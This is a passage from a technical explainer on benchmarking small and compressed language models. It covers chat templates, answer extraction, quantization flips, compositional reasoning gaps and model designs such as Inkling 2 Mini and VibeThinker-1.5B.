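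Instruction-tuned models are also sensitive to the chat template, the special markers that show where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. These markers differ between model families. If the test software leaves them out, the model may treat the question as text to continue, and if the software uses another family's markers, the model may not recognize them. Some base models also need a marker. Gu and colleagues note that every prompt for Google's Gemma should start with one.

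When the model writes its own reply, a program has to find the answer in it. A program that takes the first standalone capital letter would record "A planet's core is mostly iron, so B" as A. Small models fail to follow the requested format more often than large ones, so they lose more marks this way. Publishers should report how many replies their software could not read and how it treated them.

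A language model can mark the replies instead, but it makes different mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues compared automatic judges with human markers before choosing versions of GPT-4, but found that the judge still sometimes accepted nonsense. The small models they tested scored lower under a standard testing program than under the judge, while large models scored well under both. The program may have been too strict, the judge too lenient, or the prompts too different. In any case, a reader can't fairly compare one small model's score from a judge with another's from a program.

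A token limit can also cause a model to be marked wrong on a problem it could have solved. If a model needs 600 tokens to solve a problem and the limit is 500, the software cuts it off before it gives its answer. This affects reasoning models most. Artificial Analysis ranks models that run on phones under three different answer limits.

### When small models beat large ones

A long reply may also give a model more chances to make a mistake. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, argues that this explains why small models sometimes beat large ones. Hakim tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, and compared the average accuracy of the small models (up to 10 billion parameters) and the large ones (at least 70 billion) on each problem. The small models did better on 115 problems (7.7%), by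 an average of 28.4 points.

Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models and told them to keep their replies brief, with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' typical reply shrank from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points, so their lead over the large models shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8.

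The large models moved ahead on two of the five benchmarks. They went from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 ahead on GSM8K problems, and from 27.3 behind to 15.9 ahead on science problems from MMLU. But the selection contained only 13 problems from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU. Brevity did not help the large models on BoolQ, where models answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the small models' lead grew slightly.

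Hakim's choice of problems limits the conclusion considerably. A model's success on a particular problem depends partly on luck, such as whether the wording suits it. Picking the problems on which large models did badly also picks those on which they were unlucky, so almost any new prompt would probably raise their scores. Rerunning the old prompt as a control does not remove this effect, because the models always chose the most probable token and would tend to repeat the same mistakes. The selection rule also guarantees the small models' lead on all 115 problems, so that lead is not evidence of the systematic effect Hakim infers from it.

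Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, partly because the experiment used large models that strongly tend to write too much. Two of the four models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, are also below the study's threshold for a large model.

The experiment doesn't include the same test on the other 1,370 problems. A gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of the problems adds about 2 points to the overall score. If brief replies lowered the large models' scores by just 2.2 points on the rest, the overall gain would disappear. The experiment shows that a small model's lead on particular problems can depend on the prompt, but not that large models should generally give shorter answers or that standard prompts hide a large part of their ability.

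### Why a compressed model needs its own test

Developers can compress a model by storing its parameters in fewer bits (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning). They often repair a pruned model through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another.

The abstract of *ThinkSLM* says that quantization preserves reasoning ability. That holds for the larger models in the study, but its GSM8K results for the Qwen2.5 family show a different picture at the small end:

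| Parameters | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 46.8% | 46.9% | 34.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| 3 billion | 84.7% | 85.2% | 81.8% |
| 7 billion | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| 14 billion | 94.3% | 94.5% | 94.7% |

Compressing the models to 8 bits barely changed their scores. At 4 bits, the smallest model lost 12 points, while the 14-billion-parameter model lost none. Compression can also do damage that barely affects GSM8K scores. The 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model lost only about a point on GSM8K, but its success rate at sorting lists of 16 positive and negative numbers fell from 47.0% to 15.7%.

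Pruning did more harm. A pruned Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.9% on GSM8K, compared with about 83% for the original. Srivastava and colleagues found that pruned models often wrote nonsense on other benchmarks, even when they did reasonably well on GSM8K. Developers had mostly used GSM8K itself as training data to repair the pruned models, so it was the test most likely to understate the damage. Since these models had usually been both pruned and distilled, the results do not show how much harm each step did, and they are not evidence against using distillation to train small models in general.

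In *Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models*, Rahimov (2026) tested seven models with 1 to 4 billion parameters at 16 bits and at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the models lost 1.7% to 5.1% of their 16-bit scores on HellaSwag. On multilingual mathematics, the five models with a usable 16-bit score lost 12% to 23% of it. SmolLM2-1.7B's score on GSM8K fell from 49.1% to 40.2%, while Qwen2.5-3B's improved slightly.

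The abilities that declined most also differed between models. The average agreement between two models' rankings was only 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Readers therefore can't predict a 4-bit score by applying a standard correction to the 16-bit one. Rahimov ran each test once and used a single compression method, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. SmolLM2's 57% loss in programming needs particular caution because Rahimov marks it as the only result that used a chat template.

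### Equal scores, different answers

*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that compressing five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters lowered their accuracy by at most 3.1 points. But a model's answers may change even when its score stays the same.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. With six quantization methods, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

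Quantization corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong, even though a wrong answer has only one way to become right and a right answer has several ways to become wrong. This happens because models are usually less sure of their wrong answers. Quantization shifts the probabilities a little, which is enough to change an answer when the top two options are close. Wrong answers therefore change more often, and when they do, they switch to the right option somewhat more often than chance.

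For example, suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 four-option questions right. Compression changes 10% of its right answers, so it loses 50 marks. Compression also changes 20% of its 500 wrong answers, and 45 of those 100 become right. The score drops by only half a percentage point, from 50% to 49.5%, but 95 answers have flipped between right and wrong, and another 55 have changed from one wrong option to another.

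Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, measured all such changes in Qwen3-0.6B on 8,398 questions:

| Build | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit build |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 49.5% | – |
| 6 bits | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 4 bits | 36.8% | 50.6% |
| 3 bits | 24.6% | not given here |

The 6-bit build scored slightly higher than the 8-bit one, yet it gave a different answer to almost one question in six. Khan and T simulated a very simple form of rounding, and the methods in phone software may do less damage at 4 bits.

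How much this matters depends on the use. Two builds with the same accuracy on a closely matching test are equally good for someone choosing a model for the first time, but if a developer checks an app's replies on one build and then ships another, the earlier checks no longer cover every reply. Dutta and colleagues also found that builds with more flips did worse in written conversations, although GPT-4 scored the conversations and the models had at least 6 billion parameters.

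Score differences between builds can also have causes other than compression. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) found that no quantized build of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made exactly the same decisions as the original. It lists ARC scores of 0.741 for the original Llama-3B, 0.628 at 8 bits and about 0.62 at 5 bits. Nearly all of the drop came between the original and 8 bits, the mildest compression, where other studies found almost no drop. Vicuna-7B gained 10 points at the same step. A change of software or prompt between the original and compressed builds seems a more likely cause than the rounding.

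### What to check before comparing two scores

The name of the benchmark and the number of worked examples are not enough, as the two versions of "25-shot ARC-Challenge" showed. A reader also needs to know:

- which version of the model the testers ran, at how many bits, with which compression method and in which software
- whether they compared full texts, asked for a letter or marked a written reply, and how they corrected for answer length
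- the exact prompt, including any worked examples, the chat template and whether reasoning was on
- the marking program or judge, and the share of replies it could not read
- the token budget, and how many replies reached it
- which items they used and how many times they ran them, since sampling error remains even when everything else matches

If a publisher leaves out these details, the safest way to compare two models is to run both in the same software, using the builds that will go on the phone.

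## Questions that test only one ability

A benchmark score covers only the abilities that the questions require, and many questions require just one, such as recalling a fact or doing a sum. People often ask an assistant to do things that require several. For example, to say which of three trains will get someone to a 3 o'clock meeting, a model has to find the right lines of a timetable, add the walk from the station and compare the results.

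### Two meanings of "one dimension"

Single-dimensional questions and unidimensional tests are different things, and neither implies the other. A reader can judge from a question whether it depends mainly on one ability, but checking whether one ability explains how models differ on a whole test requires the models' answers.

A test might have 50 questions about capital cities and 50 sums. Every question is single-dimensional, because it tests only one ability. If one model gets 45 capitals and 20 sums right, and another gets 20 capitals and 45 sums, both score 65 despite having very different abilities, so the test is not unidimensional. Another test might have 100 word problems that all require both reading and arithmetic, so none of them is single-dimensional. That test is still unidimensional if the models that solve the hard problems also solve nearly all the easy ones, because a single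 number then describes each model well.

Ackerman (2003) describes the chance of a right answer as a curve when a question tests one ability and as a surface when it tests two. With two abilities, a strong reader who is weak at arithmetic can have the same chance as someone with the opposite strengths. *The use of unidimensional parameter estimates of multidimensional items in adaptive testing*, a study of computerised tests, found that fitting a one-ability model to questions that need two tends to "filter out" the second dimension. A single number can therefore fit the answers fairly well even when the questions need several abilities.

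### Why testers ask for one ability at a time

Questions that test only one ability are easy to mark. "What is the capital of Australia?" has one right answer, and a short program can check for it. A wrong answer also helps the developer see what to fix. A model that gets capitals wrong may need a way to look facts up, and one that gets sums wrong may need a calculator. Small models can do many single steps that they can't yet combine, so these questions are also less likely to produce a floor effect.

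A question that tests only one ability makes it clear which ability the model should use. A sum requires arithmetic, whereas a person's request usually leaves the model to work out which ability it needs. The model may then have to combine abilities, using the result of one step in the next, and sustain them over a long task without losing track. A model can do well on every single-ability question in a suite and still be bad at all of this.

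### How errors multiply

Small differences between models grow on tasks with several steps, even if combining the steps adds no difficulty of its own. If success on each step is independent and equally likely, the chance of getting the whole task right is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Steps in the task | Model with 80% per step | Model with 95% per step | Difference |
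|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| 2 | 64% | 90% | 26 points |
| 3 | 51% | 86% | 35 points |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 49 points |

Someone who saw only the single-step scores might consider the first model nearly as good. On three-step tasks it fails about half the time, while the second fails one time in seven. (The difference eventually shrinks again. At 20 steps it is back to 35 points, because the weaker model is almost at zero.)

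Real steps need not be independent. If a model fails both steps on the same hard problems, a model with 80% on each step could get 80% of two-step tasks right. If its failures never coincide, it would get only 60%. The multiplied figure of 64% is still a useful prediction, especially when testers pair steps at random, and the combination gap measures how far a model departs from it:

combination gap = score on combined questions − (score on step 1 × score on step 2)

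If the model with 80% on each step gets 50% of the combined questions right, its combination gap is 50 − 64 = −14 points. Lucky guesses can create a false gap. On four-option questions, a score of 80% corresponds to knowing about 73% of the answers. If the model has to write out its answer to the combined question, a fairer prediction than 64% is therefore 0.73 × 0.73, or about 54%.

The gap also has a larger sampling error than a single score, because it depends on three scores. With 200 questions in each set, the margin of error in this example is about 9 points either way.

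### Chained arithmetic

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap by joining pairs of problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, given that a third of the world's 27 remaining unicorns live there and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, becomes X in the second problem, which is to find the size of Timothy's locker. Peter's locker holds X cubic inches and is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's holds 48 cubic inches. Neither problem is harder than usual, and the model only has to use the first answer in the second problem.

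Each model answered 1,200 chained pairs, as well as the separate problems. Most models scored lower on the pairs than the product of their scores on the separate problems. In four model families, this gap was 2 to 12 times as large for the cheaper model as for the more expensive one, although the cheaper model's ordinary GSM8K score was similar or only slightly lower. Such ratios can be large because the better model's gap is close to zero, but some models' scores were also low in absolute terms. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-IT, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, scored above 80% on the competition problems in MATH but below 60% on the chained school problems.

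Contamination does not seem to explain the gap. The researchers changed a number in each second problem to make the pairs, and most models solved the changed problems about as often as the originals. The second problem distracted some models, which overlooked words such as "each" or "per month" in the first. More often, models solved the first problem but got the second wrong. When the second problem was in the same prompt but did not need the first answer, models solved it almost as well as on its own. Having to use an earlier result therefore made the second problem harder, beyond any effect of the longer prompt.

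### Mixing skills in one piece of writing

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can combine skills in writing. For each task, they drew a topic and several skills at random from lists of 100 topics and 101 language skills. One task was to write at most two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and *modus ponens* (reasoning from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). There are almost 17 million combinations of three skills and a topic, so a model is unlikely to have seen a suitable answer in training.

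GPT-4 marked the replies, giving one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. Each model had three attempts at 100 combinations, and the best attempt counted.

| Model | Full marks with two skills | Three skills | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22% | 5% | 2% |
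| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% |

Standard benchmarks did not predict these results well. Qwen-14B-Chat beat LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on academic knowledge, programming and school mathematics, but got full marks on only 16% of the two-skill tasks.

The exact figures depend heavily on the judge. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat got full marks 53% of the time when LLaMA-2-70B-Chat graded a smaller sample, compared with 5% when GPT-4 was the judge. Yu and colleagues read some of the replies and found GPT-4 more accurate, but noticed that both judges favoured models from their own family.

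The experiment also did not test each skill alone, so it lacks the scores needed to calculate a combination gap. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat showed both skills in only 11% of the two-skill tasks, even when it was allowed to miss one of the other requirements. It may have been unable to combine the skills, or unable to fit even one into a single sentence. Chained arithmetic is better evidence that combining skills is hard in itself, because the same models solved the parts separately.

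### Whether newer models still have the gap

The models in both studies are now old, but newer small models still do worse when they have to connect two facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 pairs of well-known facts, such as which country Hamlet came from and what that country's capital is.

| Model | First fact alone | Second fact alone | Combined question | Combined question, reworded |
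|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

On the first wording, the combination gaps are −40, −35 and −45 points. The models typically stopped halfway and answered "Denmark" when asked for the capital. With only 20 questions, a score of 12 is compatible with a true rate between about 39% and 78%, but even the top of that range is well below the 95% to 100% expected from the single-fact scores. A suite that tested only the single facts would have given all three models nearly perfect scores.

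*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) used a different measure, the share of combined questions a model fails although it can do every step. This share fell from 72% for Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, so large models have the problem too. Reasoning models did better. The share was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. Writing down the intermediate answer probably helps because the model can then treat the second step as an ordinary question.

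Long chains of simple steps are much less of a problem. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 models that anyone can download, including Google's small Gemma-4 E2B, on logic chains of up to 128 steps. Most scored at or near 100% on chains of up to 64 steps. A model that got each step right 99% of the time, independently, would get only 53% of 64-step chains right, so these models must have been far more reliable than that at each step. All five instruction-tuned models still scored 100% at 128 steps. Among the small reasoning models, only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B clearly fell behind, at 70% (uncertainty range 48% to 86%).

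These results are good evidence that small models can sustain a simple operation, but are less informative about whether they can select and combine different operations. The perfect score of one larger model, gpt-oss-20b, excludes two runs that reached the length limit, even though stopping before the end is one way of failing to sustain a task.

Sustaining effort is harder when each part of a task needs long reasoning. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated questions into one prompt. They picked questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three when asked alone, then ran the model on these questions again to get a fair baseline. Combining the questions still lowered accuracy by more than independent errors would predict, except on two sets of questions that needed little reasoning. Even Claude Opus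 5 lost about 7 points on graduate-level science questions when it received ten at once.

The losses on a full set of science questions, in groups of six, were often larger for small models:

| Model | One question at a time | Six at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 66.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 49.1% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% |

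Size does not explain the pattern by itself, since the Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters lost about the same. Li and colleagues found that models write less reasoning per question as the number of questions, *k*, increases:

reasoning per question ≈ reasoning for the question alone × *k*^(−0.54)

The exponent is the median over the models and datasets tested. With six questions in a prompt, each gets about 38% as much reasoning as it would alone. That is enough for easy questions but often too little for those that need long reasoning. The finding covers only independent questions, so it concerns the amount of work in a prompt, not the passing of results between steps.

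In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a much larger failure on whole mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 broke 354 problems into steps, and six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters tried each step alone and then the full problem. On 33–48% of the problems, a model solved every tested step but never the full problem, even when the prompt listed the steps and their answers. The range fell to 24–37% after the researchers removed probable marking errors.

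These shares don't estimate how often the failure happens in general, because the researchers kept only problems on which the base version of Qwen3-8B could do the steps but not the whole. They also counted a step as solved if one of eight attempts was right. They never tested the models separately on the last step, which joins the others, because its answer would have given away the solution. Some of the models may have been unable to do that step.

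Wang and colleagues re-examined 18 cases that they had classed as genuine failures to combine steps. With the step answers in the prompt, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B solved 16 of them at least once. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers. One case was still a clear failure to combine steps. Qwen3-8B solved each step alone in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem all eight times when given both step answers, while gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts.

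### Which abilities a benchmark depends on

It is obvious which abilities the questions discussed so far need, but for most benchmarks readers have only a label such as "mathematics" or "logic". In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried to check such labels by disabling parts of a model and seeing which scores fell.

They first defined ten abilities, based on research into human intelligence, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Human reviewers who saw a sample picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time. For each ability, the researchers then estimated how much every parameter contributed to the model's answers. They did this by multiplying the parameter's value by the rate at which changing it would change the model's error. They set the most important 1.024% of parameters to zero, counting only the layers that process each token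 separately, and ran ten ordinary benchmarks again. The impact of an ability on a benchmark is:

impact = (normal score − score with the ability disabled) ÷ (normal score − chance level)

An impact of 1 would mean that the model falls to chance without the ability, and 0 that nothing changes. These are the published figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three benchmarks:

| Disabled ability | GSM8K (mathematics) | LogiQA (logic) | HumanEval (programming) |
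|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.101 |
| Common sense and causes | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.273 |
| Recall of the given text | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.149 |
| Deduction | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Finding patterns | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.168 |
| Stored factual knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.266 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.227 |
| Relations between people or things | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.328 |
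| Spatial reasoning | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.130 |
| Order and duration of events | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.243 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that several benchmark labels are misleading. GSM8K depends more on factual knowledge and on understanding relations than on quantitative reasoning. LogiQA depends more on common sense and the order of events than on deduction. CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open draw on quite different mixes of abilities, although people often group them together as tests of knowledge.

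The evidence for these rankings is weak. Outside programming, nearly all the impacts are below 0.1, and the study gives no margins of error for them. The researchers also didn't run a control in which they disabled the same number of parameters at random. If disabling random parameters lowered the scores about as much, the figures would reflect general damage rather than the loss of a particular ability.

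The method does not really remove an ability, either. With quantitative reasoning "disabled", Llama still solved 74.2% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 77.3% normally. Some of the published impact figures also don't match the scores. The formula gives an impact of 0.04 for the GSM8K drop, but the published figure is 0.06. On NQ-Open, a set of open-ended factual questions, disabling recall of the given text cut the score from 17.9% to 12.0%. The impact should be 0.33, but the published figure is 0.09. The paper also describes gains of 1 to 2 points on LogiQA when certain abilities are disabled, but an impact of −0.010 on a four-option test means a gain of at most 0.7 points.

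Even without the study, it is plausible that most benchmarks mix abilities, but how much each ability matters for a given benchmark remains uncertain. The study covers three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a smaller model might use its parameters differently. Even an accurate profile would show only which abilities a model's score depends on, not whether the model can combine them.

### Finding out why a model failed

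A wrong answer to a combined question does not by itself show which ability failed, which is the usual objection to such questions. Testers can often find out by asking for each part separately, as the studies of chained problems did. If a model knows that Hamlet was Danish and that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark but cannot name the capital of Hamlet's country, the cause is not missing facts.

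Another way to isolate one ability is to give the model help in stages. Wang and colleagues retested Qwen3-8B on 38 competition problems it had failed. Without help, it solved 2 of them at least once in eight new attempts. With a list of the right steps it solved 17, but with a list from another problem or general advice to break the problem down it solved only 5. The researchers could therefore attribute many of the failures to planning. This method needs a reliable list of steps for every problem, which is practical in mathematics but less so for everyday requests.

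When testers don't have separate questions for each ability, they can estimate abilities from questions that combine them in overlapping ways. Suppose some questions need reading and algebra, others reading and geometry, and others algebra and geometry. A model that fails mostly on the two kinds involving algebra is probably weak at algebra. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 3,811 models' answers to 9,523 questions. A language model listed the skills each question needs, software merged similar skills into 100 groups, and a statistical model estimated each tested model's level in every group.

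The human reviewers agreed with 83.6% of the skill labels they checked. When Arda and colleagues repeated the training, the skill estimates hardly changed (average correlation 0.96). On new questions, the correlation between a model's estimated skills and its accuracy was 0.73. So questions that combine several abilities carry information about the separate abilities, if enough models have answered enough of them.

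However, the statistical model doesn't separately measure how well a language model combines skills. If a language model has two skills but can't use them together, the estimates will make it look weak in one or both. Developers who relied on these estimates might train it on a skill it already has, such as algebra. Paired questions avoid this mistake because they measure each skill directly.

### Paired questions or several grades for one reply

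A suite can include both single-ability and combined questions and report their scores separately. *ChaosBench-Logic* (2026) does this for logical reasoning about chaotic systems, such as the weather. GPT-4 got 96.1% of the single-step questions right and 97.1% of those that chain several steps, but every model scored 0% on the questions that combine several requirements, such as a chain of implications and a misleading comparison. An average would partly hide this failure. But a zero for every model is a floor effect, and as with the zeros on GSM8K, the prompt or the marking may partly explain it.

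Testers can instead give the model one realistic task and grade its reply on several qualities. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained very small models to write simple children's stories and used GPT-4 to grade each story for qualities such as grammar, creativity and consistency with its opening. A story can get a good mark for grammar and a poor one for consistency, so weak models don't all score zero.

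*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach for models with 8 to 30 million parameters, small enough for a smartwatch. The model on the watch writes the first four to eight words of a reply, and a larger model in the cloud continues it. GPT-4o grades the small model's words from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, relevance, correctness, clarity and informativeness, and is instructed not to mark them down for being short. Ordinary exam questions would miss much of what matters here, because the small model never has to finish an answer.

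Grading a reply on several qualities shows what is wrong with it, but not why. A low mark for correctness could mean that the model never learned a fact or that it failed to use a fact it had learned, and only a separate question about the fact would distinguish the two. The grades may not be independent either, since a judge who likes a fluent reply may also rate it as more correct. Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of ten people and found a correlation of 0.80, but only for the overall score. That supports using the total to compare models, but it doesn't show whether the judge can tell the five qualities apart.

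How testers combine grades also determines whether they measure a model's ability to combine skills. A reply that gets 5 on four criteria and 1 on correctness still averages 4.2. Skill-Mix gives full marks only if a single reply shows every skill and meets every other requirement. That rule is hard for small models to meet, but it is closer to what users need when an answer must be relevant, clear and true at once.

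## Why a small model can be strong in one ability and weak in another

A small model can trail a large one by more in some abilities than in others, because different abilities depend on different things. One good score is therefore not enough to predict the rest. The number of facts a model stores depends heavily on its total parameters. Developers can improve its reasoning without adding parameters, by training it on suitable problems, having it generate longer answers or running the same parameters several times for each token.

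### Why facts take more room than methods

A model that has learned to subtract can use the same method on any two numbers, but knowing the capital of Peru doesn't help it name the capital of Chad. Each fact takes up its own space in the parameters, so a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *VibeThinker-3B* that reasoning with checkable answers, as in mathematics, can be compressed into few parameters, while broad knowledge needs many. They proposed this to explain their own models' results, so results from other models are a better test of it.

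Thinking Machines' model Inkling Small has less than a third of the parameters of the company's larger model, Inkling, though neither would fit on a laptop. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small scored slightly higher on two difficult academic tests, including 89% against 87% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 31% for Inkling Small and 40% for Inkling, and called the lower score typical of models with fewer total parameters. The two models' training may also differ, so size may not explain the whole nine-point gap.

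Knowing fewer facts does less harm if a model admits when it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so declining to answer costs nothing:

score = % right − (100 − % right) × share of the remaining questions answered wrongly

Of the 69% of questions that Inkling Small did not answer correctly, it answered 57% wrongly and declined the rest. Its score is therefore 31 − 69 × 0.57, or about −8 (the published score is −9 because these inputs are rounded). Inkling answered 63% of its remaining questions wrongly and scored 2. Inkling Small could have matched that score with no additional factual knowledge by reducing its 57% to 42%.

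### How Inkling 2 Mini repeats its middle layers

In November 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26.4 billion parameters and uses 3.4 billion of them for each token. Its total parameter count exceeds every usual limit for a small model, but the model needs only about 20 GB of memory and runs on a well-equipped laptop.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers. Every layer uses its own parameters to revise the list in light of the earlier text, then passes it on. The list that leaves the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. In most models, a token goes through each layer once. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers in four blocks of six, as Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, explains. The first and last blocks run once, and the two in the middle run three times, so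 the number of layer runs per token is:

6 + (12 × 3) + 6 = 48

The second and third passes use the same parameters as the first but start from the previous pass's output, so looping adds computation without adding memory. The model uses 3.4 billion parameters per token, or 5.4 billion if the repeats count separately. In the company's tests, a version without loops cost 7.5% less to train but needed 140% more computation in use to perform as well.

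Thinking Machines also trained a research variant that can run with different numbers of passes. This is a good way to isolate the effect of computation, because the parameters stay the same. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports these results:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Did more passes help? |
|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks BFS | Follow links through a long list of connections | Yes |
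| MRCR v2 | Find the right one of several similar passages in a long conversation | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts | No |
| SimpleQA Verified | Answer short factual questions | No |
| SimpleVQA | Answer factual questions about pictures | No |
| WorldVQA | Recognise things in pictures | No |

The company also measured how long a task the variant could manage without writing out any reasoning, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. Increasing the number of passes from one to three raised this length from 16 seconds to 37. On a test that requires many reasoning steps in a row, the variant kept improving up to ten passes, twice the number used in its training.

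Extra passes give a model more chances to use the information it already has. Another pass might have helped the small models that answered "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, but only if they had already stored the fact that Copenhagen is Denmark's capital.

Thinking Machines ran these tests on its own model and has a commercial interest in the results. The finding about knowledge is more credible than the others because it concerns a limit of the design the company was promoting. The company also says that Inkling 2 Mini's AA-Omniscience score is similar to those of other models its size.

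Its claim that looping lets a model reach answers in fewer tokens has some support, because the research variant wrote shorter reasoning when it made more passes. But Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) found that Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B to reach the same index score. Looping may make a model's replies shorter than they would be without it, but not necessarily shorter than another model's.

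### How search changes the result

A model can make up for missing facts by looking them up. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling 2 Mini leads downloadable models of similar size on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, two tests of difficult web research, and on MCP Atlas, a test of using software tools. *Inkling 2 Mini & Looped Transformers* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the model's MCP Atlas score as 82.7%, based on published material rather than a new test.

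A made-up example shows how much the conditions of a test can matter. Suppose two models answer questions about income tax in different countries. Model A can work out the tax 90% of the time if it has the rates, but it knows the rates for only 30% of countries. Model B manages 60% on both. If the two abilities are independent, the scores are:

| Version of the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
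| Work out the tax from rates in the prompt | 90% | 60% |
| State the rates from memory | 30% | 60% |
| Work out the tax with no rates in the prompt | 27% | 36% |
| The same, with a search tool that finds 90% of missing rates | 84% | 58% |

Model A scores higher than the other model on the reasoning test but lower on the recall test. It also scores lower on questions that need both abilities, because it does the arithmetic well but often uses the wrong rates. With search, A has the right rates for 93% of countries (the 30% it recalls from memory, plus 90% of the other 70% through search), so it again scores higher than the other model.

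This assumes that the models search whenever they need to, which requires them to detect when they can't answer a question from memory. If A detected only half of these cases and guessed wrongly in the rest, its score with search would fall from 84% to 55%.

Looking up facts also requires an internet connection. Thinking Machines' researchers took Inkling 2 Mini on a flight, where it built a playable flight simulator on a laptop in airplane mode. This mainly tested programming. The model could not have looked up a tax rate on the same flight, so anyone who wants a model for offline use should check its recall scores without tools.

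### Strong mathematics and weaker science in VibeThinker-1.5B

VibeThinker-1.5B is a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. Xu, Zhou and colleagues made it from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model that Alibaba had trained mostly on mathematics (*Tiny Model, Big Logic*, 2025).

They first trained it on worked solutions and saved copies along the way. For each of four areas of mathematics, they picked the copy most likely to find a right answer at least once in several attempts. Averaging the parameters of these copies gave them a model that could try many different approaches. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful replies more likely. The researchers gave the most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time:

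weight = exp(−λ × D), where D = *p* ln(2*p*) + (1 − *p*) ln(2(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and λ controls how sharply the weight falls as *p* moves away from 0.5. A problem with *p* = 0.5 has a weight of 1. If λ is 1, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time has a weight of 0.69. The model therefore learns most from problems it solves about half the time. The computing for both stages cost about $7,800.

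The paper compares the result with other models on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, and on GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (the starting point) | 1.5 billion | 4.3 | 0.6 | 16.4 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 74.4 | 50.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36.8 | 23.6 | 40.1 |
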